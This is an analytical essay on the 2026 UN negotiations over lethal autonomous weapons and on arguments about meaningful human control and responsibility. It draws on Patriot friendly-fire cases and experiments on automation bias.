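Pakistan objected that no other actor could exercise the control. People set the area, duration and target profile, and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. If "human" describes only the judgement, a reader may conclude that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control". Norway called the inverted word order "already a major concession", but was prepared to accept it if the rest of the text preserved the idea of human control. Greece could accept it because the draft added that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly.

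Nobody in this exchange demanded that a person steer the weapon throughout. Norway and Pakistan supported wording that could not be read as requiring this, and the ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon. It requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack.

Governments disagreed over whether a judgement made before launch is enough. The chair's proposal let humans exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the expected effects, that the attack will be lawful. Norway read this to mean that a determination before activation would always be enough. But Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. Norway argued that this duty requires them to reassess as circumstances change.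 It proposed, building on an Irish text, that people "must retain the capacity to give effect to such judgments" while the system operates.

Pakistan gave the clearest argument for this addition. A commander can act with all due diligence, conclude in good faith that an attack will be lawful, and still lack the capacity to restrain the weapon if that conclusion turns out to be wrong.

Singapore thought the proposal unworkable and gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that its wording did not require anyone to watch constantly. It required that people be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon when the law calls for one. Israel went further and objected to the determination itself, at least if a human had to make one for each use. Israel thought the text should require a lawful outcome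 and let states decide how to reach it.

Norway's reply seems adequate for a gun like the Phalanx, since the law can hardly require a sailor to reconsider in the few seconds before a missile hits the ship. A munition that searches for hours is different. In the case of the radar that moves to the ferry terminal, the officer's determination at launch may have been sound. Israel's wording would require only that the use be lawful, and the chair's would require only that determination. Norway's would also require that the officer have some way to act on the news that the radar had moved.

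States also left it unclear how binding the listed measures are. The ICRC treated them as a minimum for every autonomous weapon and noted that they set no maximum area or duration. Israel called them practical tools that might help in some circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan would have preferred an obligation but accepted the ambiguous wording.

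There was a similar argument over the number of engagements, which the chair's proposal for that week had dropped from the list of limits. The chair's side regarded it as part of the "scale" of an operation. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back because a weapon that must stop for reauthorisation after a set number of strikes stays closer to what the commander intended. Such a limit would have partly addressed Article 36's worry that a whole afternoon of strikes could count as one attack.

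### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report determines which weapons this applies to. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as covering a combination of weapons and components "that is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, if no human operator intervenes. The December draft had "can identify, select, and engage" and did not mention loss of life in its main sentence.

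Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch ruled out reading the reference to loss of life as an exemption for weapons that people use only against objects. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. A system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals based on these criteria and had not adopted them.

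On this reading, the Phalanx qualifies because it can shoot down a crewed aircraft, although its main job is to shoot down missiles. A drone like Anduril's Altius also qualifies, even if its users always make the final decision themselves. Under this definition, unlike under the loop metaphor, a drone stays in the same category when its users change their policy.

Aurel Sari, the legal scholar who wrote the EJIL: Talk! article, thinks the paragraph may now cover too much. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that the weapon needs to work. A military weather station, in Sari's example, may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without them. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the arrangement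 can change from one strike to the next. Sensors and software that are merely capable of contributing might then count as parts of an autonomous weapon, and states might have to review their legality as they do with new weapons. But In den Bosch maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one and only avoids terms that delegations understood differently.

An exception to the definition caused more difficulty. In the December draft, a weapon still counted as autonomous if a human had set the parameters of its targets. The adopted version treats weapons that people direct at a "specific group of targets" differently. The word "specific" was added during the last week. Nigeria supported it for clarity, according to another United Nations transcript, but delegations still asked what it meant.

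In den Bosch answered that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the weapon still meets the definition. So the definition would exclude missiles that divide a line of tanks among themselves after an operator has seen the line, but include a munition looking for "radars of this model".

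Cases in between are harder to classify. The drones in the Ukrainian raid of June 2025 would apparently fall outside the definition, because operators selected the groups of targets, although software helped choose which aircraft in each group to hit. In den Bosch's explanation sets no limit on how large a group may be or how long ago someone identified it. A commander might designate the vehicles in a valley and send a drone that arrives an hour later, when some have left and others have come. The commander determined the group, but the drone would have to identify which vehicles still belong to it.

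The report says the definition may change later, and In den Bosch called the definition a "working characterization". Sari expects the unresolved questions to come up again in any future negotiations.

### The Review Conference

The group could only make recommendations, so it asked the Seventh Review Conference, where the parties to the convention would meet in November, to endorse its text and decide what should happen next.

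By then there were two proposals for negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries had called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, which is a treaty added to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chairs the committee, then proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks. While diplomats were consulting on his proposal, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

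In *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a briefing on human control completed on 6 November, the German parliament's research service judged a binding protocol rather unlikely because the United States and Russia opposed one.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that the parties instead told the group of experts to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted it, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots criticised the new mandate as diluted.

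Both assessments are fair. The earlier mandate was for elements of an instrument, while the new one is for the instrument itself. But the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can use the same rule to block a treaty in 2028.

In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Seventy of them are parties to the convention, which is more than half of its members. During the conference the figure rose to 98, but it measures something broader. Stop Killer Robots appears to count all 98 as supporters in its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, whereas Jurist describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The rise therefore doesn't show that 22 governments changed their minds in two months.

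### The argument over binding rules

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a protocol. Austria explained why at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that without common rules, each state would develop its own interpretation of what the law requires of autonomous weapons, and the law would lose force as the interpretations multiplied. It also said that another round of discussion would not resolve what the last one had left open, and that the technology was advancing too fast to wait. The argument about interpretations is a good one, because delegations that adopted the same report disagree about whether its measures are a minimum or a list of suggestions.

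The ICRC also wants a treaty, but with rules that are not in the September report, the most important being a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC argues in its working paper that it is difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a serious risk of unlawful killing. Those at risk include civilians and also soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, who are no longer lawful targets and whom a weapon would have to recognise as such. The ICRC also expects that armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons, and that states would use them in policing, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort. In December, two weeks after the conference, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an article on the ICRC's blog, again called for a ban.

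Russia rejects new restrictions. Its delegate said at the September meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI, that human control is an important way of ensuring compliance, and that each state should decide what form the control takes. Its best argument was that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce the harm that war does. If they turn out to be more accurate than the weapons they replace, a ban on all of them would lead to more deaths. But the drafts prohibited only weapons that cannot comply with the law and regulated the others, so accurate weapons that can comply would still be allowed.

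Turkey joined the consensus in September but recorded a long list of reservations. It said the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. In its view, a system may act autonomously, including to navigate and protect itself, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Turkey also does not want the report to become the basis for a binding treaty. Its strongest point concerns the word "must", which occurs throughout the report. Some of the rules the report restates come from Additional Protocol I, which Turkey has chosen not to join, and it does not want to take on that treaty's obligations by joining a consensus on a technical document.

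China committed itself to less at the preparatory meeting where Austria and Russia also spoke, a week after the group adopted its report. It welcomed the report, supported the continued development of rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. This position is compatible with either a protocol or a non-binding framework. The argument for consensus is that rules on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the states that build the most advanced ones, but consensus also lets any of those states block the rules.

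The United States prefers voluntary norms. ThePrint reported during the March session that the United States, like Russia, says existing law is sufficient. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes the delegations at that session as sharply divided. In the September debate, by other delegations' accounts, the United States accepted that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, but wanted this to include measures they take before using the weapon. It also wanted any assessment to rest on good faith and the information reasonably available at the time.

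American policy already has its own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The best argument for "appropriate" is that no fixed level suits every weapon. A rule strict enough for a munition that searches a port for hours would make a ship's defensive gun unusable, because the gun has only seconds to fire. The GGE concedes this in its own drafts by using the term "context-appropriate", which means much the same.

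The directive is also more concrete than anything the GGE has adopted. It requires realistic testing, senior approval and limits on the time and area of an engagement. But it applies only to the American armed forces, and the US government can rewrite it without consulting other governments.

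## The argument that humans remain the decisive element

In Geneva, Israel pointed out that people exercise judgement when they design a weapon, plan its mission and activate it. This is the start of a longer argument, which many officials and some scholars accept at least in part:

1. People design, test, authorise and activate every autonomous weapon.
2. By these choices they fix what it may attack, where and for how long.
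3. The attack therefore belongs to them, since the machine only carries out what they set in motion.
4. So they are responsible for it, as they would be with any other weapon.

Supporters rely partly on how armed forces choose targets in practice and partly on the law.

### Control across the targeting process

Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a compound through cloud without seeing it. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, the aim points, a recommended mix of weapons and an estimate of the harm to civilians. In the air, the pilot has to trust the aircraft's computer, the bomb's satellite guidance and the superiors who vetted the compound. Some pilots know even less, because when a target turns up during a flight, headquarters may pass on only what they need to hit it. Ekelhof notes that they may not even know what type of target it is.

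People can argue either way about whether such a pilot makes an informed decision, but Ekelhof thinks this is the wrong question, because many people share control and those who approve a target often do so before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Ekelhof calls this "distributed control" and would ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions. On this view, rules based on a mistaken picture of current practice could weaken existing law. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) applies the same idea to strategic, operational and tactical decisions, each of which can influence the others.

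Some supporters of meaningful human control reply that they never meant control by the operator alone. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says that the earliest version of the concept did not require physical control over the weapon, and that human control includes all the structures people create to manage war. There is therefore little disagreement that control can be exercised early and by many people.

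However, the F-16 case is less informative about autonomous weapons than it seems. The pilot did not need to judge the compound because other people had studied that specific compound and a commander had approved it as a target. A munition like Harpy, which searches for any radar of a certain model, may hit one that nobody has judged. Distributed control explains how an organisation can divide the judgement about a target among several people, but with a munition like Harpy there may be no such judgement.

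### The legal version

The legal version of the argument starts from the fact that the law of armed conflict binds people. The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law works only through what human beings decide and do. That includes the decision to launch, which the ICRC regards as always human. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) uses a related point to defend autonomous weapons. It argues that the principle of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, so a critic has to show that people cannot use autonomous weapons lawfully.

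This establishes who has the duties, but not whether they can fulfil them. The ICRC itself gives an example in which they can't: a weapon so opaque that its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it does. It considers using such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing". Machine learning makes this worse if the weapon's behaviour can change during the attack. The human who launched the weapon is still answerable for it, but did not control its effects.

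Sari raises a more specific difficulty in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, classifying the target under the law, and establishing which particular person or object the attack will hit. An officer may know before launch that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object a sensor later detects is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

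Courts have also examined how particular targets were classified. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried General Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence could not rely on the mere possibility that enemy forces had been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence to support classifying the specific target as military and found none.

Sari concludes that nobody can finish verifying the target when activating an autonomous weapon, because the particular target is still unknown, so the machine may have to do part of the verification. This weakens the third step of the argument, because the attack then depends on a finding that no person made. The ICRC, by contrast, wants people to have completed their legal assessments by activation, so it would let the user launch only where the type of target practically settles the legal question, as with warships.

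Sari's account also supports the second step. Even with an autonomous weapon, target selection is never fully automatic, because people draw up lists of possible and forbidden targets and write the criteria that the machine applies.

### Causing an attack and deciding its outcome

The first step is true, but it shows only that people are a necessary cause of the attack. A car's engineers are a necessary cause of any crash the car is later in, but nobody would say they decided that it should crash.

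In criminal law, the difference can affect who goes to prison. *Humanity in War*, an article on individual responsibility for war crimes, accepts that every loop includes a human decision-maker somewhere, because even a fully autonomous weapon needs someone to activate it. But the legal test of causation requires only that the person's contribution was necessary, and pressing a button is enough. The operator may also have pressed it intentionally. A court could therefore convict an operator who had only a few seconds to decide and no information except what the machine provided. The article concludes that the law should also require effective control before holding the operator responsible.

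A commander who activates a weapon does more than the engineers who built it, because the commander could have refused and so decides whether an attack happens. That may be the most important decision in the chain, but it does not determine what the weapon hits.

Landmines show how little the first two steps establish. People design, test, authorise and lay mines, and they choose the field and how much weight sets a mine off. If that were enough, a minefield would still be under human control when a farmer stepped on a mine twenty years later. Supporters of the argument can answer that mines have a crude trigger and often no time limit, whereas a modern weapon can have a precise target profile and switch itself off after an hour. That is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend on how good the limits are rather than on the fact that people set them, which is also true of mines.

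### How much the limits settle: an illustration

The people who plan an attack with an autonomous weapon choose a class of targets but, as Article 36 notes in *Targeting people* (2019), do not specify when and where the weapon will apply force. How much this matters depends on factors such as the size of the search area. In an invented example, a weapon searches for mobile rocket launchers in an area with 0.2 civilian lorries per square kilometre that look like launchers. It has a 2 percent chance of misidentifying each lorry and can strike everything it identifies as a target. The expected number of wrongful engagements is the density of look-alikes times the area times the error rate. This is 0.2 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.4 for 100 square kilometres and 0.04 for 10 square kilometres.

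The larger area is realistic. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes a munition for the US Air Force with a planned search area of 33 square miles (about 85 square kilometres).

The table compares three ways to reduce the risk tenfold. The last column assumes that the weapon's mistakes are independent of one another.

| Case | Look-alikes in the area | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
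|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km², 2% error | 20 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 10 km², 2% error | 2 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 100 km² in a place with a tenth as many lorries, 2% error | 2 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 100 km², 0.2% error | 20 | 0.04 | 4% |

These figures support the argument that humans remain decisive. Engineers might need years to cut the error rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, but a commander can reduce the risk as much by changing a line in an order. Anyone who can do that has real control over the risk, even if they exercise it before launch. Time limits work similarly. Suppose a quarter of the lorries in the larger area are replaced by new ones every hour. In two hours the weapon will encounter ten more lorries, and the expected number of wrongful engagements will rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

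But nobody has judged whether any particular lorry is a rocket launcher. If the weapon destroys one and kills its driver, the commander can truthfully say that the estimate allowed for such a mistake, but not that anyone had identified that lorry as a rocket launcher. The risk is also small only for a single mission. At 0.04 expected wrongful engagements per mission, the expected number over 25 missions is one.

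Dividing up the search does not help by itself, either. Ten missions of 10 square kilometres that together cover the original area still add up to 0.4. The total falls if people learn something between missions. For example, they might discover that half the look-alikes are parked around a dairy in one of the ten sectors and leave that sector out, which would bring the total down to 0.2. A small search area is therefore valuable partly because it gives people more occasions to judge.

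The commander also has to trust the error rate, which engineers measured in tests that may not resemble the place where the weapon is used. An average can also hide a much worse risk. Suppose all twenty lorries are the same model of milk tanker. There may be a 2 percent chance that the weapon misidentifies this model and destroys all twenty, rather than an independent 2 percent chance for each lorry. The expected number of lorries destroyed by mistake is still 0.4, but a commander might accept one of these risks and refuse the other.

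Setting limits in advance works best when people already know the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), accept that control at the planning stage can have some value if planners know the target exists and can map it with reasonable certainty. With a loitering weapon, they argue, this kind of control leaves the state with a duty to protect civilians but without the ability to influence events through its agents. In the example, the commander still has that duty when the eleventh lorry arrives, but may no longer be able to act on it.

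### Many hands

Many people can each control part of an attack without any of them deciding on it. Trabucco's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, for the Modern War Institute, begins with an imaginary case of this kind. A Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area, predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests authorisation to strike. Its operators are still deliberating when the drone fires, with one second left, and kills six noncombatants.

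Trabucco objects that the public discussion would concern only the operator, although developers set the boundaries of the drone's behaviour and a planner authorised it to strike in remote areas. These people did have chances to exercise control much earlier, but each of them can also say someone else was responsible. The developers did not send the drone there. The planner allowed strikes only in remote areas, and the vehicle was in one. The operators had neither approved nor rejected the strike. People made all the choices that led to the strike, but nobody decided to attack that vehicle. Trabucco doesn't claim that the stages together amount to meaningful human control.

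Armed forces have long divided responsibility. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command can settle who answers for an autonomous weapon. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever the machines do.

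Such arrangements would at least give courts and victims someone to hold responsible. A general might also insist on small search areas and good tests to avoid blame. But accepting the blame doesn't give the general any more power over the weapon once it is searching. The original argument is that people are responsible for a weapon because they control it, but making someone responsible doesn't show that they have control.

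### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow thinks nobody could fairly be blamed for what sufficiently advanced weapons do. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft understood the situation and acted for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, rather than because of a malfunction. A human who did this would be charged with war crimes.

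The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If the weapon also learns from experience, it may make choices they could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The usual view is that the commanding officer is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, just as an artillery officer accepts the risk that shells will land off target and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow replies that this treats a "smart" weapon as if it were merely inaccurate. If the machine chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does but do not determine it. Punishing the officer therefore becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

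Sparrow thinks that a machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires the capacity to suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be a moral person. Its destruction would then matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would bring no moral gain.

Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that we owe our enemies at least this. Using autonomous weapons would therefore be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who took the blame. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but cannot bear full moral responsibility themselves.

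This argument has a limited scope. Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. Harpy matches radio signals to a profile and has no reasons of its own, so the officer who launches it can be responsible in the same way as an artillery officer. The responsibility gap would arise with machines that form their own aims, or at least learn enough to depart from the ones people gave them.

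Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that a responsibility gap would open even then. They use the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children and sent them to fight, and he is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. An adult who gives a dangerous task to someone not quite competent to do it is negligent. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument, arguing that it presupposes something incoherent.

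The reply about negligence seems right for a commander who had reason to doubt the weapon. It is less convincing if the weapon had passed every test and worked well for years. Simpson and Müller address failures in reliable technology with what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to have. If a bridge collapses because a lorry driver ignored its weight limit, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But if the builders met the proper standard and the bridge fell in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame.

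Simpson and Müller apply this to weapons. Regulators have to set the standard, engineers have to meet it, and commanders have to stay within the specified conditions of use. If everyone does so and the weapon still kills a civilian, there may be nobody to blame. They consider this acceptable provided that the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human force would and that the risk is as low as is technologically feasible. They compare the weapon to a dam that might burst but puts the villagers below it at less risk than natural floods did.

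The first condition compares the weapon with human crews searching the same ground. In the lorry example, the weapon is safer than the crews if they would misidentify 3 percent of the look-alikes, and more dangerous if they would misidentify 1 percent, whether the area is 10 square kilometres or 100. Reducing the area lowers the number of civilians at risk, but it doesn't make the weapon any better than the crews. The comparison also has to cover the whole war, since an army might send out a cheap weapon far more often than it would send crews.

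Simpson and Müller make a good case that autonomous weapons could be permissible, but they give up part of the claim that humans are always responsible. They compare the weapon's owners to a company that sells a useful malaria drug knowing that it will make a few patients hallucinate. The company is responsible in the sense that it may owe compensation, although it did nothing wrong. Some victims of autonomous weapons might likewise be owed compensation even though no one is to blame.

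### How AI affects the people who remain in the chain

An obvious remedy is to require a person to approve every strike. Sparrow agrees that this would avoid the gap for a time, but expects armies to abandon it as battles get faster and enemies attack the radio links. Even while the requirement lasted, people could still rely on computers to identify targets. If a computer labels aircraft on a pilot's display as friend or foe, for example, the pilot makes the final decision but depends on those labels.

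The political theorist Elke Schwarz develops this worry into a general objection in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, which criticises the assumption that weapons are neutral tools people use for their own purposes. In a post for the ICRC, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Schwarz compares a landline with a smartphone. Both let people talk at a distance, but the smartphone has also changed what people pay attention to and what they expect of each other. Targeting software may likewise change how soldiers think about a target.

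One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that aimed to find, identify and engage targets three times as fast as the manual process. The software recommends possible targets, and a human chooses among them. An Army engineer likened it to an extra soldier in the tank. According to the argument that humans remain decisive, the crew is still in control because it chooses the target. Schwarz thinks this choice may be much less free than it looks, for three reasons.

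People use quick, automatic reasoning for routine matters and slower deliberation for serious ones. Schwarz argues that fast computer systems encourage quick reasoning, which tends to make people dismiss doubts and ignore missing evidence. Psychologists call the resulting excessive trust in these systems automation bias.

People also know too little about what the software is doing. An operator who receives a questionable order usually knows something about the commander's training and prejudices, and may be able to challenge the order on those grounds. A model can also be biased, for instance because some kinds of people were rare in its training data, but the operator may have no way to notice.

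Lastly, people often have too little time. Guns like the Phalanx complete an engagement within seconds. Schwarz thinks that even when people have more time, a system that predicts events and recommends an action creates a sense of urgency, so they act when they ought to deliberate.

Schwarz therefore doubts that people can keep the control that a morally meaningful decision requires, and fears that soldiers will gradually lose the ability to make such decisions. But Schwarz still considers meaningful human control useful as a legal concept, because it secures a minimum of human involvement.

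One reply is that soldiers have always acted on information that someone or something else sorted for them, as Ekelhof's F-16 pilot does. *Humanity in War* mentions this reply but argues that the new systems make the problem worse, because operators know they will have to justify themselves if they overrule the machine and it turns out to have been right.

Another reply is that training and better design can help. Amoroso and Tamburrini want soldiers to learn where a system is likely to fail, and want systems to explain their suggestions in terms people can understand. They admitted in 2019 that more advanced AI could not yet do this well enough. Schwarz concedes that training and experience might overcome the tendency to trust machines too much, but objects that frequent software updates may prevent operators from learning how a system behaves. Armies could reduce that problem by leaving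 the software unchanged during a campaign, but they would then have to tolerate any faults they discovered.

Schwarz's objections are most convincing when someone has to approve a target within seconds. Planners who set a search area and a target profile may have days to think, and can ask for more information. If Schwarz is right about hurried decisions, a tight limit set in advance may sometimes give people better control than a last-second approval. Planners also depend on software, however. The commander looking for rocket launchers can limit the search to 10 square kilometres, but can hardly check whether the error rate there is really 2 percent.

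## What operators do when a machine recommends the target

The value of a last-second approval depends on how operators use it. Soldiers have worked for decades with systems that classify a target and leave a person to approve or stop the attack, and some of the resulting mistakes are well documented. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

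### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion its task was to intercept ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

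In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, a Patriot crew's radar screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. They fired, having had about one minute to decide.

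The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria were very broad, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq might have. A descending Tornado happened to fit them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. Coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about what else was in the air.

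The inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was about to change. But the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's own investigation found no negligence by the crew, who had followed the rules of engagement.

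After this, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, describes their approach in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Units left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that it could not engage until someone made a launcher ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

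In the Tornado case, a crew made a decision based on bad information. In the F/A-18 case, a person's action set off the launch, but it is hard to say that anyone decided to attack. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. Hawley considered this unwarranted because both crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the errors to decisions that others had made years before. Designers automated what they could and expected operators to do the rest, without checking whether people were able to. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training never covered the problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to have done well, the Army came to trust the automatic mode and cut crew training. According to an Army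 briefing quoted in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), controllers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft "have atrophied".

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the thirty days of the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,000 sorties but 18 percent of its eleven engagements. When real threats are this rare, even a tiny rate of misclassification produces a large share of the alarms. An operator may therefore be right that the computer hardly ever mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile and still be badly wrong about whether the symbol now on the screen is a missile.

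Two accidents cannot show how often operators correct the machine, because no board of inquiry would have met if a crew had rejected a false alarm in time.

### The shrinking job of the air defence operator

To find out whether Patriot was typical, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They found that engineers had handed more and more of the targeting process to software, usually in small upgrades. Several short-range systems, including the Dutch-built Goalkeeper, the French Crotale and the Russian Pantsir-S1, need only about six seconds in automatic mode to go from detecting a target to engaging it. The estimate for the longer-range Russian S-400 is nine to ten seconds.

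Bode and Watts argue that the operator's task has become both minimal and impossibly complex. The operator has little to do most of the time, but must then understand in seconds a situation that the computer has been tracking all along. The general who asked Hawley to investigate the Patriot shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay vigilant under such conditions. In Hawley's experience, the American requirement of "positive human control" over such systems had little effect, because officials considered it met as long as someone was at the console.

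Bode and Watts acknowledge that the catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and that a system that can run automatically may seldom do so under the rules of engagement. A six-second reaction time is therefore a measure of the machine's capability, and an operator may have longer to decide. Their conclusion that such systems have lowered the accepted standard of human control is an interpretation, but it fits the Patriot record.

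### Experiments with automation bias

Unlike accident reports, experiments can at least partly separate the effect of trust in a machine from the effects of poor training, faulty radios and fear. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest such experiment on military decisions, which tested 9,000 adults, a thousand each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

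Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by comparing its features with a guide. They first practised on five pictures with no time limit and were told after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds, and some features were partly or completely hidden. After each answer, they usually received advice and could change their minds. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants read either that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing and training were still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random. These three variations made eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice.

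Participants changed their answer after 23 percent of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Other effects were small. Describing the AI as well tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, and the harder rounds raised it by 3.5. After AI advice, people who had got every practice picture right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got them all wrong.

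These figures measure how often people changed their minds, which is not the same as automation bias. Half the advice was correct, and a decision aid is meant to help people switch to correct answers. The participants were also bad at the task, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures, when guessing would give about 2.5. Someone who can't identify the aircraft and accepts the computer's answer isn't ignoring better evidence.

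In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) address the first of these problems. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted how often people changed their answer to match wrong advice from an AI, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check. The cadets did so in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice and the comparison group in 9 percent, but the advice was wrong in only about half of these rounds. In those, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

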